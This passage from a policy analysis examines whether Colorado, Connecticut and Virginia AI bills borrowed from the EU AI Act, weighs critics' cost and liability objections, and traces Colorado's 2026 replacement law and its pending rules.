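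Early drafts showing who inserted the European passages could settle whether the Forum exported European law, as could emails in which Forum staff suggested wording to the sponsors. Speaker lists and slides would show when the EU officials spoke and what they recommended. But the group met in confidence under the Chatham House Rule, which normally lets participants use what they hear without revealing who said it. The Forum applied the rule more strictly, barring participants from sharing detailed information about the conversations with outsiders or even with other Forum staff. On the public evidence, the Forum probably helped arrange the EU presentations, but the claim that it exported European law is unproven.

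The group lost momentum after the Forum left. Privacy Daily's *Conn. Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI, Privacy Bills* (2025) described it as paused in April. On 26 September 2025, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) held the first meeting of its State AI Policy Forum, which Rodriguez regards as a continuation of the same group. CITP announced that a committee of legislators would again guide the topics, that the Chatham House Rule would apply, and that it would add an advisory council of academics. Princeton became involved 16 months after Colorado's bill became law, so it had no part in the 2024 texts.

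### The route through privacy law

Some European ideas had reached the legislators before the AI Act existed. Rodriguez and Maroney had both sponsored state privacy laws, and companies subject to the GDPR were already writing assessments of risky uses of personal data. David Stauss, the privacy lawyer on the Regulatory Oversight Podcast, noted that Colorado's privacy law required similar assessments, so the AI law's requirement was "nothing new to privacy professionals".

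The drafting of that requirement shows how a European idea could be adapted to existing state law. One proposal would have required companies to file every AI impact assessment with Colorado's attorney general. Stauss recalled doubts that the office had the server space to store them or the staff to read them. The drafters instead let the attorney general request an assessment when needed, as Colorado's privacy law already did.

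The legislators' advisers also came largely from the privacy field. The Forum and EPIC had specialised in privacy before they turned to AI. Before the 2024 sessions, Maroney spoke about state AI legislation at the first AI governance conference held by the IAPP, the association of privacy professionals.

Ball described the same community less sympathetically in Hyperdimensional. In his account, privacy laws in Europe and America had created an industry of compliance professionals. When AI became fashionable, these professionals, along with academics, activists, legislators and company lobbyists, settled on a "similar playbook" in which the EU would pass a comprehensive law and American states would follow with narrower ones. Ball cites no document or participant as evidence of such a plan, and people with the same training and experience could have produced similar laws without one.

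A background in privacy law helps explain why the sponsors were comfortable with impact assessments, but not why some passages match the AI Act almost word for word. Those passages came from at least two versions of the Act, so whoever supplied them had probably followed the negotiations for months. The passages could have come from an EU official or from the privacy lawyers and scholars who, according to Miller, followed the EU's work closely and gave presentations to the group.

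## Were the "Brussels effect" objections sound, and what became of the borrowed rules?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the phrase "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU's borders. Companies that sell in Europe may follow European rules everywhere, because running two versions of a product costs more than running one. Other governments may also copy the rules into their own law. Bradford thinks the first can lead to the second, since a company that already pays to comply with a European rule has a reason to lobby for the same rule at home, so that its domestic competitors have to pay too.

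Critics of the state AI bills objected to governments copying the EU AI Act. Lobbying by companies that already complied can't explain this copying, because in early 2024 no company yet had to follow the Act's high-risk rules. The states were borrowing untested rules, which was itself a reason for caution, but the critics concentrated on other objections.

### Did the states import the AI Act?

Dean Ball made the case for the "Brussels effect" objections in Hyperdimensional in February 2025, calling it "a fact" that the state bills were "importations of major parts of the AI Act". His best evidence was Virginia's House Bill 2094, which repeated all four of the EU's exemptions from the high-risk label with small wording changes. He also printed the two laws' impact assessment requirements one after the other, and noted that a Texas bill drew heavily on the EU's list of banned practices.

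Ball was right about the exemptions. The impact assessments are weaker evidence of EU influence, since a California bill, AB 331, had already included them in January 2023, before EU negotiators agreed to add their own version to the AI Act.

CSIS's *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed, What’s Next*, by Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, tests the claim more thoroughly. Caroli found borrowings that Ball had not listed. Virginia's definition of a general-purpose AI model had all the core elements of the EU's. Its rules on labelling synthetic content had such similar exceptions that she thought the drafters had "clearly" cribbed them. But she also found that the two laws would have worked very differently:

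| | EU AI Act | Virginia's HB 2094 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Almost 90,000 words | About 6,000 words |
| What must comply | Each high-risk system, and the companies | Only the companies |
| Duties on the maker | Nine requirements for the system and ten for the provider | Two |
| Duties on the user | Four | Three |
| Enforcement | Authorities that can inspect premises and withdraw a system from the market | The state attorney general |
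| Fines | Up to €15 million for breaches of the high-risk rules | $1,000 to $10,000 for intentional violations, less for others |

A company with ten high-risk systems would have to make all ten meet the EU's technical requirements, including those on logging, accuracy and cybersecurity. Under Virginia's bill, it could have relied on a recognised industry standard to show that it complied with most of the bill. The bill also excluded 19 other kinds of technology, from video games to antivirus software, as well as self-driving cars, which the EU treats as high-risk.

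Virginia's bill therefore did borrow from the AI Act, but much of what it borrowed made it lighter, because each of the four exemptions takes systems out of its scope. Caroli concluded that it was "simply factually incorrect" to raise the alarm about such bills as if they matched the AI Act.

That does not fully answer Ball, whose deeper complaint was about method. Both laws make companies look for discrimination and write reports about it before anyone has been harmed, whereas civil rights law mostly acts afterwards. But this objection is to preventive regulation in general, and it applies equally to AB 331, a California bill that took the same approach.

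### The 17% estimate

Ball also argued that the bills would cost too much. He relied on a study of the AI Act's costs that the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, had prepared for the European Commission. He took it to show that compliance could add up to 17% to any corporate spending on AI, and he used this figure as a rough guide to the cost of the American bills.

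*Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021), by the same researchers as the study, had already corrected that reading. It was a reply to the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, which had used the 17% figure in 2021 to predict that the AI Act would cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. The figure covers only high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total, and it applies in full only to a company that meets none of the requirements already. If high-risk systems account for a tenth of AI spending, compliance costs are at most 1.7% of all AI spending.

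Ball gave 5–15% of AI spending as the more typical cost. He may have misread the Commission's estimate that 5–15% of AI *systems* would be high-risk.

Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center for Data Innovation's paper, had a partial defence. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), published a few weeks before the correction, he said that his figure included the cost of a quality management system, the formal internal procedures that the AI Act requires of providers. Commission staff answered that most companies making AI already had one. CEPS put the cost of a new system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year for maintenance. That is a serious expense for a small firm, but the Colorado and Connecticut bills did not require developers to have one.

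The state bills could still be expensive to comply with. The European figure mainly covers the work of companies that build AI, while the state bills put much of the work on the far more numerous companies that use it. Ball also pointed out that the study predates ChatGPT. A manager who asks a chatbot to sort résumés might make the business a deployer without realising it, and the European study cannot be used to estimate what that would have cost in Colorado.

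### Who could sue?

Ball thought the American bills were harsher than the EU's law in one respect. He wrote that almost all of them made developers liable for negligence, often including small firms and people who release open-source software, and that anyone could sue under the bills in Virginia and New Mexico. But the EU had just backed away from a separate proposal on AI liability.

Ball was right that the duty of reasonable care went beyond the AI Act. But companies fear negligence law mainly because injured people can sue for damages, and under Colorado's 2024 act only the attorney general could sue. Connecticut's bill likewise relied on the attorney general to prove a lack of care. CSIS reports that Virginia's bill also gave overall enforcement to the attorney general, so either Ball was mistaken or the legislature changed the bill after he wrote. The objection therefore has some force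 for New Mexico, but little for the Connecticut and Colorado bills that started the argument.

### Competitiveness and the patchwork

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the argument to Connecticut's legislature two weeks after Ball's article. Thierer (2025), in *R Street Testimony in Opposition to CT SB 2*, urged the committee to reject "Europe's failed policy model". He cited Ball's article for the claim that the states were duplicating that model, so his testimony is not independent support for it. His own evidence was that the United States had 19 of the world's 25 largest digital companies and Europe had two, a gap he attributed largely to Europe presuming new technology harmful before any harm had happened.

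The AI Act cannot have caused that gap. When Thierer repeated the argument to a congressional subcommittee in May 2025, the Act had been in force for about nine months and its high-risk duties had not begun. *European Union AI regulation is both model and warning for U.S. lawmakers* (Gross, 2025) reported several replies. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, said that the Act was too new to have had much effect, but that Europe's longer-standing preference for privacy and transparency did seem to have "serious costs" for innovation. Stavros Gadinis, of the Berkeley Center for Law and Business, put more weight on Europe's thinner market for technical workers and shortage of finance. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, named immigration policy, lenient bankruptcy laws and a tolerance for risk as further American advantages. Thierer's case is strongest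 against European digital regulation as a whole, weaker against the AI Act, and weakest against state bills that copied a few parts of the Act.

His better argument was that discrimination is already illegal, whether or not a company uses AI, so Connecticut could enforce the laws it had. But people can hardly complain about a score if they don't know that software scored them. This supports requiring companies to tell people about the software, though it doesn't show that every employer needs an annual impact assessment.

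The sponsors also argued on economic grounds that if states agreed on common rules, companies would not have to follow a different law in each. Thierer shared the worry about a patchwork but wanted Congress to solve it. He told the subcommittee that American companies risked getting caught between the Brussels effect and a "Sacramento Effect" of excessive state and local rules. At the same hearing, Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce said that the EU had passed the AI Act to prevent such a patchwork among its own members.

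The sponsors had a sensible plan to avoid a patchwork of state laws by sharing rules, but it depended on many states adopting them. Only Colorado did, so its act became the first piece of a patchwork. Even the bills that failed differed a good deal, as Ball complained.

### The retreat

Virginia was the first state to retreat from the borrowed rules. Its Senate passed HB 2094 by 21 votes to 19 in February 2025, and Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on 24 March. Caroli attributes the veto to the state's "Republican majority" and the Trump administration's opposition to regulation. The administration's opposition is a plausible reason, but Democrats controlled both chambers of Virginia's legislature at the time. Caroli also argues that the bill's resemblance to the AI Act cannot have been the reason, because the resemblance was slight. That doesn't follow, since Youngkin could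 have believed the critics even if they were wrong.

In Connecticut, Maroney's second bill had already moved towards disclosure by May 2025. Its exemptions still followed the AI Act, so the drafters were relying partly on European wording to ease the burden on business.

Colorado's retreat took two years. In June 2024, a month after signing the act, Governor Polis joined Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser in a letter promising the state's technology companies a task force to address their fears of high costs and lost jobs. The task force reported in January 2025 that its members agreed only on "relatively minor" changes. They could not agree on the definition of a "substantial factor" or on the duty of care, which together determined whom the law covered and what it required. Attempts to amend the act failed that year, as EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*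 (2026) recounts, and legislators postponed it from February to 30 June 2026.

On 9 April 2026, less than three months before Colorado's AI Act was due to take effect, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI argued that the act violated free speech and equal protection, burdened interstate commerce, and was too vague. The US Justice Department joined the case about two weeks later with its own equal protection claim. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* described this as the Trump administration's first move in court against state regulation of AI.

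The court had not tested those arguments when the legislature acted. xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser jointly asked the court for a pause because legislators might soon replace the act. The court agreed on 27 April. Its order suspended enforcement until xAI filed its request for an injunction (Gibson, 2026, *xAI v. Weiser*). Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, less than three weeks later.

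### Was Europe the reason?

Local business opposition probably did more than the European-influence argument to bring down Colorado's act, and it started earlier. Before the legislature voted in 2024, a group of small AI developers and entrepreneurs wrote that the bill would "severely stifle innovation" and called its definitions "vague and overbroad". Polis complained in his signing letter of a "complex compliance regime", and Lamont had similar fears for Connecticut's technology sector. These complaints all came months before Ball's article, and none depended on where the rules came from. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, a law firm's account of the replacement, describes years of negotiation between consumer advocates and companies worried about cost, with many in the industry warning that technology firms would avoid the state.

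Federal pressure probably explains why the deal came when it did, but it too had little to do with Europe. The Justice Department attacked the law on equal protection grounds. In July 2026, two months after the repeal, a federal proposal still singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). That concept, the part of the law Washington disliked most, came from the Biden White House by way of California.

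The charge that the legislators were importing European law seems to have harmed coordination among them more than it harmed Colorado's act. The Future of Privacy Forum stopped supporting the working group within two weeks of Ball's article, and the group's meetings soon paused.

### What Colorado kept

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaces "high-risk" AI systems with "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data to produce scores, rankings, recommendations or similar output for decisions about people. The law applies when the output *materially influences* a consequential decision, which requires it to be more than a trivial factor and to affect the outcome.

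Most of the text that came from the AI Act is gone, but so are some of the largest American parts:

| Part of the 2024 act | Main source | In the 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| "High-risk" label | Probably the EU | Gone |
| Exemption for a "narrow procedural task" | EU | Kept, with new conditions |
| Exemption for detecting patterns in past decisions | EU | Gone |
| Special rule for systems that keep learning | EU | Gone |
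| Risk programme as an "iterative process" | EU wording | Gone |
| Duty of reasonable care | American negligence law | Gone |
| Yearly impact assessments | California's AB 331 | Gone |
| Separate duties for developers and deployers | Probably AB 331 | Kept |

The surviving exemption is now closer to the EU's, which does not cover systems that profile people. The new law exempts narrow procedural tasks only if they do not "generate a prediction or inference about a consumer" or materially influence the decision. This condition has much the same effect as the EU's, although nothing indicates that the drafters borrowed it.

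Under the new law, the retailer with the résumé-scoring software no longer has to run a risk programme or assess the software every year. It must post a notice that it uses the software and, within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, explain in plain language what part the software played. The applicant can ask to correct wrong personal data and to have a person reconsider the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The software company must tell the retailer what the product is for, what kinds of data it was trained on and where it should not be used.

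Two changes run counter to the critics' objections. The 2024 act exempted some small employers from some of its requirements, while the new law has no exemption based on size. The new law also addresses private lawsuits more directly than Ball's objection might suggest. It creates no new right to sue, but it confirms that people can bring claims against both developers and deployers under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, and it requires courts to divide liability according to fault. It voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination.

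Lawyers and commentators disagree about how much Colorado gave up. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) stresses the loss of the duty to prevent discrimination. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) sees a shift in focus from the technology to its results. The second reading is fair for rejected applicants, who keep most of their rights to information and review, but the change was a retreat for anyone who hoped that companies would find discrimination before it hurt people.

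### Where the rules stood in December 2026

Connecticut also has a new law, Senate Bill 5 of 2026. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that its first duties began on 1 October. One requires employers to disclose, when they give official notice of mass layoffs, whether AI was involved. The EU AI Act has no such rule.

Colorado's law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but its details are still in dispute. By that date, the attorney general must adopt rules on what companies tell rejected applicants and how human review works. The state's Department of Law published an interim draft on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first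 obligations. The department had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The Chamber also objected that the department had not estimated what the rules would cost, and it wanted a narrower test for when software materially influences a decision. Much the same dispute defeated the task force in 2025. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules. Jena Griswold, elected attorney general in November, will be responsible for enforcing the final rules.

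xAI's lawsuit was apparently still open in October, though the act it challenged no longer existed. The federal government had not displaced the state laws either. The House of Representatives voted in 2025 for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a process for challenging state AI laws. On 20 November 2026, Zweifel-Keegan still expected Colorado's law to start on time (*A view from DC*, 2026).

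California's rules on automated decisions, made under its privacy law, start on the same day. They cover only software that substantially replaces human judgment, and only at companies above certain thresholds of revenue or data use, whereas Colorado also covers software that merely influences the decision, at organisations of any size, including non-profits. An employer that hires in both states will have to apply both tests.
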